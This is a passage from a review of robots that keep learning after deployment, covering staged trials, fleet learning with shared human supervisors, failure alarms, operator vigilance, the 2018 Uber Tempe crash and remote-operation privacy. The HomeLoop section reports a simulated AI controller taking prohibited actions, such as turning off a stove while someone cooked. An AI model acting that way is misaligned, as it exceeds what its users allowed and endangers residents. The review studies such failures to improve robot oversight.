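Her diary gives a different impression. In the first three sessions, she cancelled proposals to be safe, sometimes more than she wanted to. From about the twelfth session, she let the robot carry out many of them and reported that the work had become easier. She could type notes on a laptop at the start of a session while watching the tablet. But she also wrote that the "robot was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them", and even late in training she tended to reject valid proposals.

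The researchers attribute the constant workload mainly to the robot making proposals too often for the supervisor to assess each one properly. Her habit of skipping could also have slowed the learning, because the program treats a refused action as a bad one. The study had only one supervisor, so it can't show whether someone else would have delegated more.

The workload result also bears on when to remove a supervisor. If the researchers had waited for the share of accepted proposals to rise, the robot might never have worked alone. Yet when it did, the children's game results were close to those under supervision. The acceptance rate depends on the supervisor's habits as well as the robot's ability, much as takeover rates do in the laboratory trials.

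### A library trial from 2025

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest recent field trial. It reports the procedure and the daily number of interventions for Scanford, a robot that spent ten days over two weeks photographing shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers in the photographs. A program then checked the model's answers against the library catalogue, looking for similar text and the right order of books. Photographs that passed became training data, so nobody had to label them.

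The robot scanned 2,103 shelves. The model identified the books correctly in 32.4% of the test images before retraining and 71.8% afterwards. The test images all came from the same library, and there were only 71 of them, so the second figure has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 81%. Most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data.

People had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each, to put the robot back in the middle of an aisle. Twelve of the interventions happened on one day, when the robot worked among shelves with three levels instead of the usual seven. Grannen and colleagues suspect that the low shelves made its distance sensor less reliable. The robot saved librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of work, minus up to about two hours for the interventions, if nobody had to watch it the rest of the time.

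Unlike with the waste robots, retraining Scanford changed only how its model read books. The arm and wheels followed programmed rules throughout, so the interventions could not improve the robot's driving. Grannen and colleagues describe no practice stage before the library. No published field trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the waste study's whole sequence, in which a policy that controls the robot's movements trains in simulation, practises in a controlled room and keeps learning in public use.

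### Deciding when a robot may move on

Herzog and colleagues say they moved to the offices once the policy reached "satisfying performance" in the classrooms, but they give no threshold. In the SPARC study, the supervised stage ended after 25 children, however well the robot was doing. Both choices are reasonable in research, where the people who built the robot are on hand, but another team could not use either as a safety rule.

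Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) describe a more formal process in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*. Between 2023 and 2025, they assessed a park-cleaning robot, a robot that cleaned pedestrian underpasses and a library assistant in increasingly realistic settings. A panel with experts in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and economics set the tests and the pass or fail criteria in advance. It could adapt the other measures to each robot, but every robot needed a safety assessment. The study did not examine robots that learn, though its procedure could apply to them.

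The safety experts could not reuse industrial tests unchanged because those tests assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. A park also has children and older people who may not recognise a danger or be able to move away from it. A robot could therefore pass an industrial test and still be unsafe for people in a park.

Criteria are also easier to apply if each stage uses the same measure. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends a small set of core measures for simulation, laboratory checks, short pilots and field studies. The waste study kept the same measure only for its prepared scenes. If the team had also counted objects in ordinary office waste, readers could compare the 84% from the classrooms with performance in everyday work.

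*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) notes that a policy fine-tuned on new data may perform worse than the one already in use. If a robot receives a new checkpoint every week, then a month after passing the test for the offices, it will be running a different version from the one tested.

### What practice can teach, and what it leaves out

In a practice room, a robot can try to pinch a flattened crisp packet hundreds of times in a week without getting in anyone's way, and it can practise on the same kind of objects that it will handle later. This practice can also correct what the robot learned badly in simulation. When the simulator modelled crisp packets as rigid, the policy learned to give up as soon as it saw one, and did the same on the real robot. The researchers had to notice this problem before they could fix it by simulating soft packets.

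Practice rooms can also become gradually harder. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) proposes a modern facility of this kind that would add clutter, time pressure, moving targets and poorer sensor readings as the robot improves. But the designers still choose the difficulties. The waste team rebuilt common office scenes and left out food scraps, books and other objects that turned up too rarely, though a robot is least likely to have practised with rare objects.

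A single practice environment can also make a robot look more capable than it is. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested a general-purpose AI model as the controller of a simulated household robot. The model's results in the main test house implied a 60.3% success rate, but its success rate on the same set of tasks across ten other homes was only 42.0%. In those homes, it also took prohibited actions in 15 attempts, such as turning off the stove while a resident was cooking. It had taken none in the main house. The test was simulated and the model was not learning, but the results show why success in one house is weak evidence of success in another.

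In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz moved a learning robot from simulation to a laboratory and then to the atrium of a university building. The robot picked up a block, put it in a bowl and tipped it out again, and passers-by could press a button to mark each action as a success or a failure. In the laboratory, an expert marked 391 actions as successes and 21 as failures (95% successes). In the atrium, passers-by marked 95 as successes and 68 as failures (58%). The expert and the passers-by may have judged by different standards, so the drop doesn't measure the robot's performance alone.

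Supervision in the atrium trial was also unreliable. People labelled only 163 of the 496 actions. Most stayed for one or two steps of the task, and some moved the objects out of the robot's reach or tried to put them in its gripper. Many gave feedback but left once the robot made a mistake. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) describes such brief encounters as common in public spaces. Laboratory sessions would probably not reveal them, because recruited volunteers have agreed to stay.

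Rare harm is hard to detect in either setting. If a robot causes no damage in 300 practice attempts, its true damage rate could still be close to 1%. A 1% rate would mean about 23 damaging attempts a month at the waste robots' pace of 2,300 monthly office attempts. Herzog and colleagues give no count of collisions or emergency stops, so readers can't tell from their study whether the classrooms made the offices safer.

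### Why neither study measures the effect of staging

The waste study couldn't measure what staging contributes because none of its robots skipped a stage. In its tests, adding real practice to simulation raised the share of sorted objects from 67% to 84%, but that comparison concerns the amount and kind of data. Robots that had gathered the same number of attempts in offices from the start might have learned as much, though far more slowly. The study also didn't test removing the rebuilt scenes or the office recordings. The policy, the number of people in the buildings and the waste all changed over the two years, so the fall from 53% to 39% can't be attributed to any one of them.

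SPARC compared three kinds of robot, and the random choice of children makes those comparisons fairer. But the autonomous robot had always been through the supervised stage, and the passive robot never tried to help. Adding a group with an equally active robot that had learned elsewhere, for example from recordings, would have shown whether supervised practice in the school mattered. The autonomous robot also played the same game in the same schools, so the study tested what happened when the supervisor stopped controlling the robot, not what happened when it moved to a more open setting.

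A direct test would give two groups of waste-sorting robots the same starting checkpoint, number of attempts and labelling. One group would practise in classrooms before entering the offices, and the other would start in the offices. Researchers would compare both groups in buildings new to them, measuring sorted waste, damage and requests for human help. Robots that skipped the classroom practice would be less capable when they first worked around office staff, so the trial would need strict limits on force and movement from the first day.

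## Fleet trials with many robots and few supervisors

The waste-sorting robots all ran the same policy, and their attempts went into one pool of training data. Sixteen robots working for four hours gather 64 robot-hours of experience, which would take a single robot eight working days.

Mistakes spread quickly too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, measured how long a new checkpoint took to reach a fleet of 16 robots. The median was 38 seconds, and 99% of deliveries took no more than 55 seconds, so a faulty update could be ready on nearly every robot within about a minute. A wrong label can also affect the whole fleet, because a recording from one robot trains the policy that all of them use. A supervisor with many robots has to choose which one to help, whereas a supervisor with one robot can give it full attention.

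### Ten robots and two supervisors

Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), by the roboticist Ryan Hoque, turns this choice into a mathematical problem. In interactive fleet learning, N robots share one policy, M people can take control of them remotely, and the policy learns from every takeover. Hoque argues that people can't monitor several robots at once and tire easily, so a program should assign them. At each time step, the program takes in the state of every robot and decides which person, if any, controls which robot. A good program achieves a high return on human effort:

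return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human actions).

The reward is summed over all robots and steps, and each step in which a person controls a robot counts as one human action. The factor M/N converts the totals into reward per robot and effort per person, and the added 1 prevents division by zero.

Suppose two supervisors look after ten towel-folding robots for 1,000 steps, and each folded towel earns 1 point. The towel counts below are invented.

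| How the supervisors help | Human actions | Towels folded | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steer all the time | 2,000 | 120 | 0.012 |
| They steer only the robots that most need it | 399 | 100 | 0.05 |
| They never steer | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Selective help gives about four times the return of constant steering, but the fleet folds 20 fewer towels. The last row has by far the highest return, although the fleet folds hardly anything. The measure is therefore useful for comparing ways of allocating help only if total output is reported next to it. It also leaves out the time people spend watching without steering or labelling recordings afterwards.

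Hoque and his co-authors propose Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods that give every robot a priority score and send people to the robots with the highest scores. For example, if there are two supervisors and robots 1, 3, 7 and 9 need help at once with scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the supervisors help robots 3 and 7 while robots 1 and 9 wait.

Waiting times rise steeply as a fleet grows. Suppose the ten robots together send one request a minute, at random times, and a takeover lasts a minute on average. The two supervisors are then each busy half the time. A third of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is 20 seconds, by the standard formula for a queue with two servers. If more robots join and the rate rises to 1.8 requests a minute, the average wait is over four minutes.

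Hoque and his colleagues tested several ways of allocating supervisors to robots in a simulation with 100 robots and ten supervisors. They also ran a physical trial in which two people remotely supervised four robot arms pushing cubes across a table. Robohub reports that the trends were roughly similar to those in simulation. The physical trial had only two robots per person, while the approach is meant for ten or more.

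The theory also assumes that all supervisors act alike. The twelve students who supervised Sirius differed widely in how often they stepped in. In a later study, six operators steered robots to pack a phone into its box, and their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. An allocation program that ignores such differences may send the least suitable supervisor to the robot that most urgently needs help.

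### Requests triggered by novelty and risk

Fleet-DAgger can take its priority scores from methods designed for a single robot, such as ThriftyDAgger (2021). ThriftyDAgger reserves a limited number of human interventions for novel or risky situations.

Its two signals detect different problems. The novelty signal is disagreement between copies of the policy. If some copies would move the gripper left and others right, the situation is probably new to the policy. The risk signal is a low estimated chance of finishing the task. The copies may agree on how to lift a glass even though the grip is too loose to hold it, and then only the risk estimate can trigger a request.

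The budget determines how high the thresholds are. If people can spare a tenth of their time for one robot, the program can set the thresholds so that about a tenth of recent readings exceed them. A robot that meets many new situations in one afternoon will then either exceed its budget or handle some of them alone.

### ARMADA's failure alarm

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, use a different trigger. Their failure detector, called FLOAT, compares the current attempt with every demonstration of the task. The policy's image encoder turns each moment into a list of numbers, and the detector calculates

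λ = minₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the distance between moment i of demonstration n and moment j of the attempt, and μᵢⱼ is the extent to which the detector matches those two moments. It chooses the matching that makes the sum as small as possible, and then the demonstration with the smallest sum. Every moment has to be matched with something, so λ is high when no demonstration resembles the attempt as a whole. An alarm sounds when λ exceeds a threshold calculated from earlier successful attempts.

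The request then joins a queue, and the first idle operator takes the oldest request in it. Unlike Fleet-DAgger's scores, this order does not depend on urgency.

Some failures are hard to repair from the robot's state when the alarm sounds, for example after a cup of marbles has tipped over. The robot therefore retraces its movements to the last moment when λ was at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the marbles back. The operator then steers the robot through the difficult part, and the recording is used for training.

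Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's accuracy, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes in which it raised no alarm, was nearly 95% on average over four tasks. In a separate comparison on hanging up a mug, accuracy was only 80%. FLOAT caught 78% of the failures and raised no alarm in 82% of the successes. If half of 100 attempts failed, FLOAT would raise 39 correct alarms and 9 false ones, and miss 11 failures. It can also be slow to react, because λ rises only after the attempt has begun to look wrong.

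ARMADA's takeover rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of testing, with retraining after the first two. The rate for Sirius, which reweights training data around takeovers and needs constant supervision, fell by 8.8 points. But ARMADA had more room to improve because it began with more takeovers, since each rewinding requires one. The size of the drop doesn't establish which system needed less help at the end. Success rates are easier to interpret, and ARMADA's rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. A version of ARMADA without rewinding improved less.

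Only one experiment involved several robots at once. Three robots folded towels in three different scenes for 20 minutes at a time, and the researchers compared them with one robot in one scene. The policy trained on data from all three did better in a fourth, unfamiliar scene. The three-robot setup had both more robots and more varied scenes, so either could explain the improvement.

### Learning While Deploying

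Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rather than ARMADA's imitation learning, to train a single VLA on eight tasks at once. Their system, Learning While Deploying, builds on the network of robots and central training computers described in *SOP*. Four of its 16 two-armed robots did the four tasks that involved restocking grocery shelves and fridges. The other 12 made tea, juice or cocktails, or packed shoes, with three robots on each task.

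Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings. Just over half were demonstrations, and most of the rest came from earlier policies or from people deliberately exploring how the tasks could fail. The fleet then worked for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of data while the policy kept updating.

An attempt earns 1 point if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. As in HIL-SERL, a learned function Q estimates the value of each action. A second model predicts how the Q values of recorded actions are distributed in a given state. The training target for Q is

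r + γᴴ · Quantτ(V(s′)),

where r is the reward over the next H = 30 movements, γ is just below 1, and Quantτ(V(s′)) is the value that a share τ of the actions recorded in the resulting state s′ do not exceed.

Suppose the recordings contain ten actions in similar states, and Q assigns 0.2 to five of them, 0.5 to three and 0.9 to two. In the four-hour session, τ is 0.9 when the predicted distribution is narrow and up to 0.3 lower when it is more spread out. Here τ is about 0.84, and the value at that quantile is 0.9. The state counts as promising because some recorded actions went well in it, even though most did not. The average, 0.43, would hide those rare successes. When the model is less certain, the lower τ makes the estimate more cautious.

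Training then takes the policy learned from demonstrations and reweights its actions by e^(Q/2), the same rule as in the drawer example with β = 2. The factor for an action valued at 0.9 is therefore only 1.4 times the factor for one valued at 0.2.

Operators took over when they judged it necessary. The system stored their actions as ordinary data and valued them by how the attempt ended, so a clumsy correction can receive a low value. By contrast, Amin and colleagues label every correction positive. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the 60 hours people spent steering, so their results don't show how much the improvement depended on takeovers.

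The final policy averaged 95% over the eight tasks, compared with 88% before the four-hour session and 76% for a policy trained only on demonstrations. These averages combine success rates for restocking with step-by-step scores for the longer tasks, where evaluators gave each step 1 point, or half a point if it needed a second try or had a minor flaw. A robot that fails one of eight steps in making tea still scores 87.5%, so the 91% average on the longer tasks does not mean that robots completed 91% of the drinks and shoeboxes.

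HG-DAgger and RECAP both averaged 85%. Neither was trained on the recordings of deliberate failures, so the larger dataset may explain part of the difference. The rise from 88% to 95% is better evidence of learning in the fleet, because it compares the same system before and after the session. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

### Ninety-six robots without further corrections

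In the largest of these trials, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience*) trained policies for five tasks on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. People first supplied demonstrations and then corrected the robots using HG-DAgger. The later stage of training used no takeovers, only the robots' own actions.

1. A robot attempts the task alone, and an operator labels the attempt a success or a failure.
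2. Successful recordings go into a shared pool.
3. After a failure, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the pool for the ten most similar stretches, comparing both camera images and joint positions.
4. It extends each stretch by one second in both directions and raises its priority in training.
5. The policy trains by imitation on the pool, drawing high-priority stretches more often, and updated versions go back to the fleet.

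Each new stretch of 30 movements starts with a priority of 0.5. After a search, the program multiplies existing priorities by 0.88, then adds 1 to the priority of any stretch that lies entirely within a match. A new stretch then has a priority of 1.44 if it matched and 0.44 if it didn't, so training draws matched stretches about three times as often. If robots keep dropping the lid of the phone box, the policy trains more on recordings in which the lid went on properly.

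The researchers had every robot collect data for the same amount of time and tested each policy in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. The columns show how many robots supplied training data.

| Task | Starting policy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| Folding T-shirts | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
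| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Success generally rose with the size of the fleet. But in all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up succeeding less often than its starting policy. The drop was 28 percentage points for packing a phone, but only two or three attempts out of 120 for flowers and T-shirts, which could be due to chance. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that small fleets recorded too few kinds of success to match the failures. With 16 robots and no search for matches, success in packing a phone was 64.2%, also below the starting policy. A developer with a handful of robots could therefore make them worse by training them on their own successes.

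Because collection time per robot was fixed, 96 robots produced about six times as much data as 16. The trial doesn't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well. The last increase, from 64 robots to 96, came with four more successes in 120 attempts, which could be due to chance.

Other methods scored lower than the new method in the same tests, but they had far less data. In phone packing, RECAP reached 75% with 1,436 recordings, and RLT reached 85% with about 40 attempts on one robot. The new method's 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts. With 16 robots, it scored 86.7%, almost the same as RLT.

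The earlier stage, with human corrections, did not benefit as consistently from more robots. For the stool, success stayed at 80% when the fleet grew from four robots to eight, then fell to 63.3% with 16. Possible explanations in the paper include limited human capacity to monitor and intervene, and changes in the data. If limited capacity caused the drop, it would be direct evidence that supervisors had too many robots to watch, but the experiment did not measure their attention.

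Removing corrections makes the success label more important. As in TIDE, a wrongly approved attempt enters the training data. Here the search may also give that attempt extra weight, because its recording probably resembles other failures more closely than a recording of a real success does. The study did not test how many wrong labels the method can tolerate.

### Controlled trials that use the word deployment

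In all these studies, "deployed" means that the robots ran a policy on real objects. None of the papers describes robots doing work that a customer was waiting for. The 96 robots packed phones at a single site, from prepared racks and in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues' robots worked at assigned stations for a set time. The waste-sorting fleet came closer to a working service because it handled ordinary office waste.

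The control makes comparisons between methods fairer. It also removes events that compete for a supervisor's attention in a working fleet, such as a customer's question. Even so, the 96-robot run had 30 equipment faults on 22 robots in under seven hours of operation. A new fault or cluster of faults began every 22 minutes on average. The software kept the rest of the fleet running, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults, but people had to repair the hardware.

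### Less steering, but as many resets

In the 96-robot run, operators labelled every attempt, reset every scene and monitored safety. The paper doesn't give the number of operators, so readers can't calculate the human effort per robot, but they can estimate it from the number of attempts.

The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, so it needed one label and one reset every 2.5 seconds. At five seconds a label, the rate at the waste-sorting stations, labelling would take nearly 14 hours of work, or two people for the whole session. Resetting takes longer because someone has to unpack the box and return the phone, charger, cable, case and manual to their places. At an assumed 30 seconds each, the resets would take 82 hours of work, or 12 people working without a break. That is one person for every eight robots, not counting anyone who labels, repairs or watches for danger.

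The robots also had to wait for the operators, whose lunch break stopped the whole fleet for an hour. During the rest of the day, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were acting. Only about one of the other 31 was idle because of a fault, so most were presumably being reset or waiting for a reset.

The work became less skilled. During the correction stage for packing a phone, people controlled 58% of the recorded steps, and steering two arms through that task is hard enough that the six operators failed in a quarter of their own attempts. Labelling and resetting need much less training, but the amount of both grows with the number of attempts, so a fleet twice as large needs about twice as many people to do them.

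ARMADA's three-robot experiment also gives little sign of a large reduction in human work per robot. The three robots together received more than twice as much human steering as the single robot in the same time, so steering per robot fell by less than a third. Yu and colleagues count the busier operator as an advantage because they aimed to collect corrections quickly. The larger reduction is in watching time, since an operator who trusts the alarm can look away, but the researchers did not measure it.

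Reward models could take over the labelling, but they might count the wrong drawer as a success. Resets are harder to automate. According to Yu and colleagues, existing automatic reset methods work only for simple, reversible actions such as picking up an object and putting it back. In tasks like packing a phone, resets may therefore limit how many robots one person can serve, even if the robots never need a correction.

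## Studies and accident reports on human supervisors

A fleet operator who trusts a failure alarm can look away between requests, but someone still has to notice failures the alarm misses. Training with corrections depends on a person who notices problems in time and responds well. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades, mostly outside robotics. Studies of robot operators are newer and small. One of the most detailed records of a supervisor failing comes from a fatal accident with a self-driving test car.

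### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why operators watching for submarines missed weak signals towards the end of their watch. His work began the study of vigilance, the ability to keep attending to a source of signals for a long time. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes two explanations of why vigilance declines. One is that watching for a rare signal is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. A more recent one is that passive monitoring gives people too little to do, so they get bored. Rest should help if attention is used up, but a bored supervisor may need a more active task.

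Boredom probably gets worse as robots improve. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) recounts the "lumberjack analogy" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls), in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring the system and responding when it fails. If a robot folds a towel every 30 seconds and fails once in 10 attempts, its supervisor has to act about every five minutes. If it fails once in 1,000, failures are over eight hours apart on average, so a supervisor could work a whole shift without seeing one. People who seldom take over also lose the skill to do it.

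Operators may also watch a robot less closely because they have come to trust it. In interviews for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, operators described moving from managing the robots closely to trusting them. They made this change faster when they watched robots complete, without help, courses similar to ones they had supervised. The operators were impressed by what the robots did alone, so their trust may have been justified, but the interviews can't show whether it would have slowed their response to a serious failure.

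### Different people, different takeovers

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. In each of four runs, the robot reached a planned point where it needed help, and the supervisor could step in once by marking a place on the map for it to go to. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, so the differences in timing came from the supervisors.

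The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 participants with moderate experience and the 5 experienced ones, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing once the effect of the scenario was set aside (partial η² = 0.10). The equivalent figure for the scenario was 31%, so what the robot was doing affected timing more than the supervisor's expertise did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people who know the robot give it more time to recover on its own. The analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent although each person made four, which probably makes the effect of expertise look more certain than it is.

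*I3L* (2026) followed three operators as they corrected a robot arm learning to hang up mugs. Each operator supervised three rounds of 25 attempts. The study reports the share of steps under human control cumulatively, which hides much of the change. The last column therefore gives an estimated average for the second and third rounds, assuming that all rounds had the same number of steps.

| Operator | Human share after round 1 | Running total after round 3 | Estimated average, rounds 2 and 3 |
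|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

The second operator at first steered twice as much as the others but later apparently steered about as much as they did. Each operator had a separate training history, so the policies may have become more alike, or the second operator may have become more tolerant.

Operators' speed also varies with experience. At JET, a fusion research facility, remote operators installing components took a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on their experience. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) also reports that they spent about 30% of their time on actions outside the normal procedure, mostly because of small misalignments.

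Even people who know how to steer a robot often give it poor corrections. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight supervisors were familiar with remote control, yet their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. However, the comparison scored each action separately by the reward it was estimated to lead to, so a correction could still help overall even if some of its steps scored badly.

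### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data, video from inside the car and records from the operator's phone.

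Uber expected the operator to watch the road and the driving system with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She had to take over in an emergency and note unusual events on a tablet. That evening she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds.

| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
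|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Has looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts steering left |

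Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. They relied on the operator to deal with real ones. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had removed two other protections. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in the passenger seat, which allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors.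 The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber also did little to check whether its operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance. The company had reason to know that phones were a problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018.

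The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites studies that found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

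The Uber crash illustrates how a company can come to depend on one person. Uber relied on an operator to catch its system's errors while it removed other protections and rarely checked whether operators were watching. A robotics laboratory would take a similar risk if it raised a robot's force limit because somebody was standing by the emergency stop, although a robot arm at a table can often stop safely and wait for help, which a car travelling at 45 miles per hour can't do. A single crash can't show how often supervisors fail. It also can't show how much of the operator's inattention came from monitoring a reliable system rather than from her decision to stream a show, although the NTSB calls long visual distraction a typical effect of complacency.

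### Eight hours of pouring coffee

Fernando Flores trains robots at Encord, a start-up in San Francisco that sells movement data to robotics companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that he can spend eight hours a day steering mechanical arms to pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He says the repetition can cause some discomfort.

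When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the recording, so the policy's training data contains no examples of recovering from a spill. Deletion can also hide fatigue. If a trainer spills more often in the seventh hour than in the first, the dataset contains fewer recordings from the seventh hour, but the remaining recordings don't show why.

Companies are also moving this work abroad. People in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control Tutor Intelligence's 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts. In May 2026, the cleaning service Gatsby had an operator in Mexico clean a home in the United States through a humanoid robot. Encord plans a remote-operation centre in California and may later move the work to cheaper places. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects people to handle the cases where robots go wrong. Operators would then spend less time steering and more time waiting, which vigilance research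 suggests is harder to do well. The newspaper describes working conditions at only a few companies and gives no injury or error rates.

### NEO in the home

The Californian company 1X Technologies makes NEO, a humanoid robot for housework. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that 1X had 10,000 preorders and expected to make its first shipment later that year. Until then, therefore, public accounts of remote operation in customers' homes described only plans and demonstrations.

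BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes how 1X expects remote operation to work. An owner schedules a chore in an app, and a 1X employee at the company's California headquarters then controls the robot, seeing through its cameras and hearing through its microphones. The robot's ears light up blue during the session, and the owner can end it at any time. Remote control is meant to happen only at the owner's request.

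1X says that remote operators of its NEO home robot will see people blurred and must stay out of areas the owner has marked off limits, according to *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, a Particle.news summary of press coverage. Blurring protects privacy, but it could make it harder for an operator to judge how close the robot's hand is to a child.

1X wants to use data from early customers' homes to make NEO more autonomous. BGR reports that owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing. Households that opt out may contribute fewer examples of their rooms and habits, so the training data may come mainly from people who are comfortable being recorded.

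The company's documents from October 2025 contain much less detail. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who places a preorder also consents to the company's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which deals mainly with contact details, payments and use of the website. Neither document mentions the robot's video or sound recordings, remote operators, blurring or off-limits areas. The privacy policy lists criteria for how long personal data is kept, including legal requirements and the company's business interest in keeping it, but sets no fixed period.

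After preordering, buyers must accept separate terms of sale, which may contain rules for remote operation. A preorder alone is poor evidence that someone has knowingly agreed to let an operator see into their home. The buyer's consent also doesn't establish that partners, children and visitors have agreed. The blue light could warn visitors that an operator is connected, but only if they know what it means.

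### How poor supervision enters the training data

When an operator takes over late, some of the robot's mistakes can be mislabelled. Sirius excludes a stretch of actions before each takeover from training. If a tired operator takes four seconds to react instead of the usual two, up to 15 more faulty actions fall outside that stretch, and the policy trains on them as ordinary robot behaviour.

If a nervous novice takes over too early, while the robot is still doing well, Sirius excludes good actions from training, and a method that treats takeovers as penalties teaches the robot to avoid those actions.

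Some errors are consistent, such as an operator's habit of tilting a charger the wrong way, and BEE would preserve them. Comparing several operators could reveal the habit, but differences between people aren't always errors. One member of a household may want towels folded in thirds and another in half. Baraka and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell poor teaching from a mistaken model of what the user wants. They also note that developers and the people who teach a robot can both introduce harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable.

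### Breaks, alerts and second reviewers

After the crash, Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. The new limits would probably not have prevented the crash. The operator's shift had begun nearly two and a half hours earlier, but she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Breaks may still help people who watch or steer robots all day, but Uber changed so many things at once that no one can tell from its experience how much shorter shifts help.

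Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. Such an alert could have interrupted many of the long glances in Tempe. It would be harder to use with several robots, because the operator has to look away from one to check another. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where people looked while they watched two robots through six camera views, then asked them why they had shifted their gaze. Gaze patterns varied between people and between scenarios. Eye tracking alone can't establish why a person looked away, and someone can look straight at a robot without noticing its mistake.

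Uber also brought back the second operator. The NTSB considers a second person useful for spotting hazards and for reminding the first to do the job. If two people each miss 10% of hazards independently, both will miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. But if each relies on the other, or if both are bored by the same uneventful drive, that figure could be much closer to 10%. The NTSB did not measure how much the second operator helped.

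A second reviewer could also check recordings before they enter training. The reviewer might catch a badly folded towel that a tired operator had approved, but would miss faults hidden from the camera if working from the same view. In the Sirius study, the best third of the students supplied better training data than the whole group, which supports being selective about whose recordings to use. A developer would still have to identify the best operators, for example by testing policies trained on each person's data.

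For dangers that develop within a second or two, automatic protection has stronger evidence behind it than any of these measures. The evidence includes Volvo's simulations and a test in which a British research centre recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Automatic braking works for hazards that engineers can define in advance. A robot that folds a towel badly or opens the wrong drawer usually leaves more time to respond, but a person may have to recognise the mistake.

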